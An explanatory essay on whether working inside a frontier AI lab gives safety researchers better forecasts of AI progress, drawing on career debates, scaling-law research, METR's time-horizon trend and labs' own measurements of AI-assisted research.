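# Does working inside an AI lab give safety researchers predictive understanding that justifies the job?

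## The dispute and the two positions

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees believe that this technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and took the job to make that less likely. Others who share this fear think nobody should work for these companies. Part of the dispute is about what employees learn. Some defenders of lab work say that safety researchers (people who aim to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, whatever their job title) need to know what drives AI progress to predict where the technology is going, and can learn this only inside a lab. Their opponents reply that no amount of such knowledge could justify the job.

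According to Buteau and Bagiński in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, many people who join AI labs for the sake of safety think the race between the companies is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction. They would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The usual reason for joining anyway is that the companies will probably keep building and already have the best models, the computing power and many of the most capable researchers.

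### The jobs

Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Governance staff write the rules a company follows when it releases a model, and some of them advise governments. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by a career-advice organisation, counts these kinds of jobs among the most useful at a lab for reducing catastrophic risk.

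A few people are employed to make forecasts. Richard Ngo, a guest on the podcast Manifold, used to work on an OpenAI governance team that forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Far more people work in sales, fundraising, product, operations or capabilities research, which lets AI systems do more or do it more cheaply.

How much people are likely to learn about the causes of progress depends on which of these jobs they take. A capabilities researcher sees which experiments succeed and fail and learns what the company tried and gave up, while a security engineer may spend years at the same company and learn little about why one model is better than the last. This is awkward for anyone who joins to understand progress, because the jobs where people learn most about it tend to be the ones that add to it. 80,000 Hours advises readers against capabilities and commercial roles unless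 they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to be enthusiastic about its success.

### Refusal, defence and the middle

Joe Rogero always answers "No" when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier lab. He argues that a lab's main product is research that brings superhuman machines nearer, and that no lab is on course to make such machines safe. He objects to safety jobs too, because he thinks most safety work at a lab either helps the company scale up further or gives it an excuse to do so, and that pressure inside the lab distorts the judgement of people who meant to resist it. Rogero credits the labs with some important alignment papers, but expects one more researcher to change very little. He would send engineers to policy groups, government institutes and independent research organisations. Although his advice has no exceptions, he calls the view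 behind it a very strong default and defends it by pointing to the consequences of lab work, so his position is more a claim about expected harm than a moral rule.

Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice despite much the same fear, and explains it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power. He left to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still judges Anthropic to be good for the world in expectation, because a leading company can set standards for testing, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually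 likely to do so. He adds that his decision depends on whether his own presence does good, not on this judgement of the company. He knows safety researchers at institutions he rates well below Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to work there.

80,000 Hours takes the middle position. It published its review in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024, and the 2024 text was still online in September 2026. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks a lab job is the most useful thing some readers could do, but that other jobs at the same companies might be extremely harmful. The answer depends on the role, how responsibly the company behaves, and the person, who should be ready to quit and less sensitive than average to money and social pressure.

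80,000 Hours became more cautious about recommending lab work when it revised *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*. The first edition's list of advantages began with the high potential of "many" roles to reduce risk; the current list has "some". The first edition also counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. The current summary omits this, and the text now warns that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions should probably not be a big reason for joining. Both editions rank lab work "among the best and most robust ways" to gain career capital specific to AI, such as skills, connections and credentials. The knowledge defence therefore makes up a larger share of the case for joining than it did in the first edition.

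The review is limited as evidence. It is based on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts, and the organisation expects it to have gaps and warns that it may quickly become outdated. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The prediction argument

Lab staff who defend their jobs by what they learn there tend to do so briefly, and each gives a different part of the argument. Danny Hernandez gave several parts in 2020, when he was a research scientist on Foresight, one of OpenAI's safety teams. He told Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that "making good forecasts starts with understanding". His team measured the inputs to AI progress so that researchers, policymakers and companies could make better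 decisions. It had found that the best systems took about 300,000 times more computation to train than those of 2012, and that better algorithms had made systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Hernandez thought that extending a measured trend was among the most reliable ways to forecast, provided the forecaster had some intuition for what would stop it. A lab might teach that intuition, but his team published both results, so anyone could then use them without working at OpenAI.

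Carlsmith wants "more direct contact with the reality" of frontier development, which he had described for years from a distance, and he says that the prospect of learning a great deal is an important part of his case for joining a lab. However, he mostly wants to learn what his own alignment plan is missing, and he does not claim that he will forecast better. 80,000 Hours comes closer to claiming that lab work gives predictive understanding. It ranks these companies "among the best places in the world" for learning about AI, the industry and where the technology is heading. It treats this as perhaps obvious, because the companies have the best models and many of the most influential people. That is a reason to expect employees to learn, but it does not show that they predict better than outsiders.

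Put together from these partial statements, the prediction argument has five premises:

1. Work at a frontier lab gives a safety researcher a mechanistic understanding of AI progress, which means a causal model of how computing power, data, algorithms and research practice make AI systems improve. (Mechanistic interpretability is something else: the study of the inside of one trained model.)
2. This understanding makes the researcher's forecasts more accurate.
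3. More accurate forecasts reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Nobody could get equally good forecasts outside the labs at lower cost.
5. The reduction in risk outweighs the harm that the job does, and no moral rule forbids the job.

Suppose a forecaster at an independent evaluation group wants to know whether AI systems are about to take over most AI research. The records that would help her, such as how much faster a lab's staff work with its newest model, belong to the companies, so she joins one. For predictive understanding to justify her move, she must first get to see those records, which a newcomer may not. Her forecasting model must then predict better than simply extending the public curves. Someone must also act on her results, so either the company must let her publish them or people inside it must change course because of them. She must have been unable to come close using public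 data or access negotiated from her old job. Finally, her forecasting model must do more to help the public prepare than to help the company speed up, although if a government can use it to see how near the change is, the company can also use it to see which input to buy more of.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). This figure is only a rough guide, because the premises are matters of degree and affect one another. For example, the more harm a job does, such as by speeding up the whole field, the more it must improve a researcher's predictions to be justified.

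### Who denies which premise

Rogero mainly disputes the last premise, because he thinks the harm of lab work outweighs any benefit. He also gives reasons to doubt three others. He expects labs to keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a newcomer would understand less than she hoped. He says that people who join to follow progress and quietly alert their allies would have little leverage, because of their low rank, disclosure rules and the limited value of what they could share. This counts against the claim that their forecasts would reduce risk. He also argues that anyone good enough for a frontier lab to hire is already good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. This point is weaker against the prediction argument than against the idea of joining to build skills, because a person may have all the skill she needs and still lack access to the lab's records.

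*Reflections on AISI*, an essay by a former Google DeepMind researcher about working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, goes further on what outsiders can do. On leaving DeepMind, the writer believed that most of the safety research worth doing fitted better inside an AI developer, which had deeper access to frontier models and worked at larger scale. The writer now calls that belief "a bad take" and sees far more room for independent research than expected, while accepting that some research goes most smoothly inside a company. This testimony carries weight because the writer has worked on both sides. However, it concerns safety research in general, and forecasting may depend more than other research on figures that companies keep private.

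*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* challenges the weighing of gain against harm by asking what a community should do instead of what one person should do. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, and said openly that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain on safety, the community would see that it might need to start restricting the work. Someone who accepts this has one more harm to weigh against the value of her forecasts, because each respected researcher who joins a lab makes a collective refusal less likely.

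The strictest opponents can accept the first four premises and still refuse the job. 80,000 Hours describes people who think it is never acceptable to do work that contributes to faster AI progress while there is no plan to make AI safe. Even this rule is narrower than the blanket position that people should never work for frontier labs, because it would allow a job that doesn't speed up AI progress.

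80,000 Hours accepts that people learn a great deal at labs. It also says there are many more good places to work on AI risk outside the companies than there used to be, and that whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on the individual case. It quotes an adviser who defends taking capabilities jobs for what they teach. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the field's effort. The adviser thinks this is small compared with the benefit of a better-informed safety researcher. The estimate is doubtful because it assumes that someone a frontier lab wants to hire contributes only as much as an average conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's reasoning because people could use it to excuse unethical conduct, but it considers a flat ban on ever doing harm for the greater good too dogmatic.

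### Other reasons for taking the job

Several other reasons for joining a lab have nothing to do with prediction, and people who join usually have more than one. A researcher may want to influence the company's decisions, be in a position to warn the public, or do alignment research on models that outsiders cannot study as closely. Labs also pay very well, and Carlsmith says the money matters to him, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own freedom and family. A lab job also teaches engineering skills and looks good on a CV, but someone can become excellent at one part of the training process without knowing why the field as a whole advances.

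If any of these reasons is sufficient, the job is justified whether or not the researcher makes better forecasts. Carlsmith's main purpose is to work on Claude's character, so he would have reason to go even if he learned nothing about the pace of AI. A harder test of the prediction argument is a researcher who could do equally good safety work elsewhere, will not change the company's decisions, and needs neither the money nor the training. Her job is justified only if the forecasts make up for all the harm it does.

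She would also need a reason to stay. An employee who resigns loses most of her influence over the company but keeps her understanding. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. His career shows that a person can leave a lab and forecast in public, but not how much of the forecast he owed to the job. Someone who joined only to understand AI progress could also leave once she had learned enough, unless her knowledge went out of date so quickly that she had to stay to keep it current.

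## What it means to understand AI progress, and when that improves a forecast

A forecaster can predict AI progress without understanding it by plotting how well the best systems have done over the past few years and continuing the line, which is called trend extrapolation. The prediction argument requires a mechanistic understanding of what produces the trend, including how much each input contributes and how a shortage of one holds back the others. With that understanding, a forecaster could estimate what would happen if, for instance, computing power stopped growing for a year while algorithms kept improving. Mechanistic interpretability would not help with this, because a researcher can trace how one trained model adds two numbers and still not know how much better next year's model will be.

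Knowing a secret is different from having a causal model, because the advantage ends when the secret becomes public. Suppose an employee knows that her company will release a model in March that scores 80% on a test where the public record is 60%. Until March, she can predict results on that test better than outsiders can. After the release, she can predict the next model no better than they can, unless she also knows why the score rose. Lab staff knew about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, earlier than the public did. Those who also knew how the models' scores rose with extra training had part of a causal model as well as a secret.

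### Models with gears

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this sort of causal model a "gears-level model". *Gears vs Behavior*, a 2019 essay on the forum, explains the idea with a sealed gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. With enough recordings of both, a statistician could predict the wheel's movement almost perfectly without knowing what is in the box. Someone with a gears-level model also makes claims about what is inside, so opening the box could prove her wrong even if all her predictions about the wheel had come true.

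Her extra knowledge helps when conditions change. If someone attaches a motor that turns the crank far faster than any hand could, or throws a switch that disconnects the gears, the statistician's recordings no longer show how the wheel will move, but a person who has seen the inside can still work it out. She can also learn from evidence about the parts when evidence about the wheel is scarce. When data are plentiful and conditions stay the same, though, a model without gears can predict very well, as the essay acknowledges.

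The author takes a real-world case from economics. Almost a century of data showed low unemployment when inflation was high, but this relationship broke down in the 1970s, when central banks pursued more inflation and several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Someone relying on the earlier data alone might have concluded that a government could keep unemployment down for good by printing money. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown because they modelled how people would come to expect inflation and change their behaviour. A trend in AI progress could fail in the same way if governments or investors reacted to it.

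An earlier essay, *Gears in understanding*, offers some tests of how many gears a model has. One is how much someone learns when the model's prediction fails. Suppose a pupil does an addition and the total doesn't match the number of tokens on his desk. If he carried the 1 only because the teacher told him to, he will learn little from the mismatch. If he knows what the 1 stands for, he can conclude that he either miscounted the tokens or made a mistake in the sum. Another test is whether someone who forgot one part of the model could work it out from the rest. The essay treats gears as a matter of degree and as separate from accuracy, so a lab employee could have a detailed, tightly connected theory of AI progress that is wrong.

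### Scaling laws

The best-developed causal models of AI progress are scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power that goes into training. Researchers usually measure the error as loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

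L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

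Making a model ten times larger multiplies its size penalty by 10^−0.34, so about 46% of the penalty remains. Chinchilla, which the same team built to test its results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Making it ten times larger would lower its size penalty from about 0.083 to 0.038, and its total loss from about 1.94 to 1.89. Training would take ten times as much computation, because the computation needed is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Using the same computation to train the original model on ten times more text would lower the loss to about 1.86. A plot of loss against release date could not have shown which option would lower the loss more.

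The formula only partly explains how models learn. Each term stands for a separate cause, but the exponents come from fitting a curve, not from a theory of why models learn. Theoretical work on much simpler networks suggests an exponent of 0.5 for model size, well above the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

Hoffmann and colleagues' main result shows why a causal model should include research practice. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Developers built ever larger models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow at about the same rate. They traced part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which controls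 how much a model changes at each step of training. The earlier experiments had used one schedule for every length of training, which made short runs look worse than they would have with matched schedules and contributed to the advice to put size first. Chinchilla used as much computing power as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Someone who forecast progress by extending the trend towards larger models would not have predicted this result.

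The 2022 formula contained an error too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla team had also rounded β enough to distort the predictions. With the published values, Chinchilla's data penalty is about twice its size penalty, which implies that the team should have used a smaller model and more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new values, both penalties are about 0.08 and the best ratio is about 20, the ratio the team used. The new fit also raises the floor, so scaling can reduce Chinchilla's loss by about a third less than the published values implied.

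Besiroglu and colleagues could find the error because the formula has separate parts. The 2022 paper had estimated the best ratio in two other ways, and the fitted formula gave a different ratio from both. Besiroglu and colleagues worked outside the lab, at the research organisation Epoch AI, and used a published chart without access to the lab's records.

More recent work casts doubt on how far such formulas can be extended. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results from the literature and searched for versions of the formula that fit the data at least as well as the version the standard procedure produced. They then extended these versions to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computing power a developer would need to reach the same loss. Part of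 this spread came from the standard procedure's failure to find the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, two versions within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also calls the formula "not a great predictive model", and reports that it does worse as the gap in computing power between the small and large models grows. The formula is more reliable for its original purpose, dividing a budget between size and text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with scale when α and β are nearly equal. A lab can therefore use the formula to plan its next training run well and still have a poor idea of the loss it will reach several runs later.

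### From loss to ability

Forecasters mostly want to know what AI systems will be able to do, and loss only partly predicts that. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and that the Chinchilla team therefore also checked its conclusions on such tasks.

OpenAI tried to predict both loss and ability while it was still training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of its own code by fitting a curve to models trained with about 10,000 times less computing power. It also used models trained with about 1,000 times less computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions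 were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

This method works only if small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI restricted its curve to problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts. If no small model has a skill, the forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from, and such skills may be the ones that matter most to a safety researcher.

GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether someone was right to take a bet given the odds, even when the bet turned out badly. Earlier models had got worse at the task as they got larger, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4. A good forecast of GPT-4's loss would not have helped, because larger models had been getting worse at the task even as their loss fell.

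A more general reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict is that they also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and one wrong answer 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The smaller model gets the question right and the larger one gets it wrong, even though the larger one gives the right answer more probability.

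Commercial decisions also affect what a company builds, so a forecaster needs to know about its customers as well as its training runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

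The 2022 formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to look for a comparable formula. It fitted an S-shaped curve, on which a model's success rate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely matched the second half. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only changed how efficiently the model approached it.

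A forecaster would want to tell these changes apart, because two methods that perform similarly early in a run can end far apart. However, extrapolating to a run twice as long is much easier than making the thousandfold extrapolations in OpenAI's report. The test problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve is little help in predicting what the model could do on other kinds.

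### METR's trend line

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures ability directly, which avoids the problem of inferring it from loss. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially with release date. This trend leaves out computing power, data and algorithms, and tracks progress only against the passing of time, which doesn't itself make models better.

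A forecaster can therefore use the trend without knowing any lab's private figures, but she has to choose which years to fit. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave three quite different doubling times. The table adds the yearly growth each would imply, and how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work).

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | From 16 to 167 hours |
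|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A larger problem is that its tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Until METR has longer tasks, forecasters cannot check whether the strongest models still follow the trend.

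The trend alone gives no reason to prefer one row of the table. Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning caused the recent acceleration, and that its easy gains will soon run out, should expect growth to slow towards the older rate, while someone who thinks AI systems have begun to speed up AI research should expect even the 89-day figure to be too slow. Both views are claims about causes, so a forecaster who relies on the trend still needs some causal model to choose which part of it to extend.

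### When a causal model should do better

A causal model should forecast better than a trend line when the past data don't include something that is about to happen. A new training method is the clearest case. Before reasoning models came out, no public curve showed how much a model could gain from longer reasoning, but a researcher with results from small experiments could have estimated it.

A shortage of text or chips could also slow progress. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than their models could use, so they rarely trained a model on the same passage twice. If developers run out of new text, the data penalty will stop shrinking at the rate in the formula, although the size penalty can still fall. A shortage of chips would have wider effects. Suppose half of each year's progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power stopped growing,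 then by simple arithmetic, progress would fall by half. It might fall further, because researchers also need computing power to find and test better algorithms.

Feedback from AI systems that do research is probably the case that matters most to people worried about catastrophe. Suppose AI makes a lab's coding and analysis ten times faster but doesn't shorten its experiments. If researchers used to spend half their time waiting for experiments, the same work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If they used to spend only a tenth of their time waiting, it goes 5.3 times as fast. A lab could measure this waiting time before the speed-up began, while a public trend line would show the difference only afterwards. The waiting time is therefore one of the better examples of a number someone might join a lab to learn.

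### When a trend line should do better

Knowing what causes a trend adds little to a forecast if the trend has long been smooth and nothing important is about to change. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that a person in the 1960s who knew only that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) would continue would have been ready to predict the internet and smartphones. She would not have needed to know how engineers would make each new generation of chips. A smooth trend can also be the sum of many separate advances that each run out eventually, so a specialist whose own method reaches its limits may wrongly conclude that the whole field is about to slow down.

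Causal models are also less reliable when they have many uncertain parts. Suppose a forecast multiplies five quantities, and the forecaster knows each only to within a factor of two. If her errors are independent, the result will typically be uncertain by a factor of about 5 (2^√5). If every estimate is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result will be wrong by a factor of 32. Extending a trend avoids this problem because the forecaster has measured the combined result directly. The formula that gave Mlodozeniec and Frei such scattered answers has only five fitted parameters and describes only one stage of training. A model of the whole field would need many more parameters, and a forecaster could adjust them until the model fitted almost any history.

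Much AI research is trial and error, and a researcher at a lab may learn that a change to the training method works without learning why. Knowing that it works helps her predict the next model if the company keeps the change, but gives her little idea of how much the method will keep improving later models.

The two approaches work best together, with a trend line as the starting point and causal knowledge as a reason to depart from it. Hernandez wanted the same combination for computer hardware, and told Koehler and colleagues that he would most like to see Moore's law forecast by someone who had spent time building chips. Such a person starts from the same trend line as everyone else but may notice earlier that the trend is about to change. If lab work helps safety researchers in this way, it will improve their forecasts mostly at a few turning points, and in the years between them their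 forecasts may be no better than an outsider's.

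## What lab staff know that outsiders cannot learn

If a causal model improves forecasts mostly at turning points, an employee has to see the turn coming before the public does. How much earlier depends on the kind of information. An unreleased model stays private until launch, when anyone can test it. A training method can stay private for longer, because a company can sell access to a model without explaining how it was trained. Failed experiments may never come out, since a company gains nothing by telling competitors which ideas to skip. A forecaster would still want to know about them, because they would help her judge how narrow the conditions for a published success were, when the publication shows only that the method worked once.

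Outsiders can learn some of a company's plans for computing power, because a data centre needs land, electricity and investors. It is harder for them to learn how the company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. Companies also track their own activity, such as how much of their research is done by AI systems, and choose which results to release and when. Finally, staff pick up know-how that nobody has written down.

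### How many months ahead

Reasoning training is the case with the clearest dates. Ashvin Nair joined OpenAI in September 2022, worked on its reasoning models, and left in 2025 for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In Latent Space's podcast interview *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he said that reinforcement learning on language models began "really clicking" around 2023. The first models were small and no better overall than existing ones, but their written reasoning was unusually accurate, and they got maths scores that would otherwise have required much more of the usual training on text. By early 2024, he thought the method worked and that high scores in the international mathematics and informatics olympiads were fairly predictable.

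OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, in September 2024. Outsiders could read a working recipe in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1. The table lists these dates with some others.

| What staff knew | When they knew it | When the public learned it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 worked | by November 2022 | March 2023 | at least 3 months |
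| Reasoning training looked promising | 2023 | September 2024 | 9 to 20 months |
| Reasoning training worked reliably | early 2024 | September 2024 | 6 to 8 months |
| How to do reasoning training | early 2024 | January 2025 | 10 to 12 months |
| A model had beaten outsiders' maths forecasts for 2027 | November 2024 | December 2024 | about 1 month |
| What Claude Mythos Preview could do | by March 2026 | May 2026 | at least 1 to 2 months |

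The three rows on reasoning training depend on one man's memory of when he and his colleagues became convinced, and early results tend to look more conclusive once a project has succeeded.

The maths row comes from The Curve, a conference on AI progress that Nair attended in November 2024. People there were betting on future scores on hard tests, including Epoch AI's FrontierMath. He remembers estimates of around 20% in 2027, although OpenAI already had models that did better. Four weeks later OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath. An OpenAI employee at the conference could have corrected an error of two years or more, but only four weeks before everyone else could.

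Nair's inside view helped him less in predicting what the scores would mean. In 2022 he would have assumed that a gold medal in the informatics olympiad meant AI was solved. OpenAI's models reached that level, but he told Latent Space that not much had changed and that companies were still struggling to automate most programming jobs. His explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model extremely good at the kinds of task it trains on and much less good at others. He learned this partly because his expectation turned out to be wrong, and the evidence for that was public.

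Lab staff's lead over outsiders on finished models seems to have shrunk. Nair's interviewer recalled that OpenAI staff used to talk of being six months ahead, and that they already had GPT-4 when they launched ChatGPT. Nair put the lead at one to two months in late 2025, reasoning that a company that holds back a better model risks losing customers to a competitor.

Mythos Preview roughly fits his figure. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that the model multiplied their output by about four. An employee could therefore have predicted in March that the model would reach the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, before METR published its time-horizon estimate in May. Some people at METR, who had tested an early version in March, could have predicted it then too.

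METR also examined the strongest internal models of four companies in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of METR's findings, none of these models was far ahead of the best publicly documented ones by the time METR reported on 19 May. If the summary is right, any lead they had was mostly gone within about three months.

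Lab staff can know more than outsiders even after a result is announced. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of 2026, for example, came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so outsiders could read the proofs but couldn't test what else the model could do or how often it failed. Employees who had watched it work could have forecast a jump in AI's ability to do research mathematics. But without a date for the first internal results, we can't tell how many months before outsiders they could have done so.

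This evidence suggests that lab staff now learn what the best models can do perhaps one to three months before outsiders. They may learn how to build them as much as a year before outsiders, though that estimate comes from a single method. A year's notice of a new training method is useful because trend lines don't predict that kind of change.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can balance without being able to say how. The need for such tacit knowledge can be an obstacle even in technical work with a large literature. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a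 working laser.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study based on interviews with designers. The designers used computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but the programs were approximate, and judging when to trust them took long experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all design work stopped for so long that no experienced designers remained, the world would partly lose the ability to make such weapons, even if the documents survived.

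Researchers at AI labs make a similar judgement when they decide whether a result from a small training run will hold in a large one. Nair spent about a year at OpenAI studying how the settings of reinforcement learning interact as training grows. He wrote little code and mostly ran batches of experiments and compared the graphs, which he told Latent Space were "just sitting in my head". Someone who remembered those graphs would probably have a better sense than an outsider of how far reinforcement learning could go.

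However, Nair could have written much of this down. Collins later distinguished relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain but don't, because it is secret or because nobody has asked. People take such knowledge with them when they leave a company. Cursor gained Nair's by hiring him, and he thinks the major labs have arrived at similar forms of reinforcement learning in one way or another.

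People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Nair did his doctorate on reinforcement learning at Berkeley from 2017 to 2022, when academics in the field believed they were making great progress. He now thinks they had mostly tuned complicated methods to fit their benchmarks. In five years of daily work, they had learned how to raise scores but little about which methods would last. Weapons designers could test their judgement against real explosions. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is a full-scale training run, but a safety researcher on another team might hear the result without ever having had to predict it.

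### The labs' measurements of AI doing AI research

Someone might also join a lab to learn how much AI is already speeding up its research, and how long its researchers still wait for experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published some of this evidence in September 2026.

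OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

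OpenAI itself gives most of the reasons for caution. Its computing power had also grown, which may explain the extra experiments as much as the agents do. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

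Anthropic's index measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, which Epoch AI designed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts this as leading the work. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records.

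How much Claude speeds up staff depends on more than its share of the work. If Claude took over 26% of the work that staff would have done anyway, and supervising it took no time, they would finish in 74% of the time, about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if much of the 26% was work that nobody would otherwise have done, and larger if Claude also saved people time on the tasks it didn't lead. The median estimate in the March staff poll was four times the output, only a month after the index put the share of work Claude led below 1%. The two figures measure different things, but a forecaster who had only the poll would form a very different picture from one who had only the index.

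A blog post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, tried to interpret Anthropic's estimates. It suggested that Anthropic might have its own model of how quickly AI progress will speed up, and that this model might differ substantially from public ones. If so, outsiders lack the company's reasoning as well as its data.

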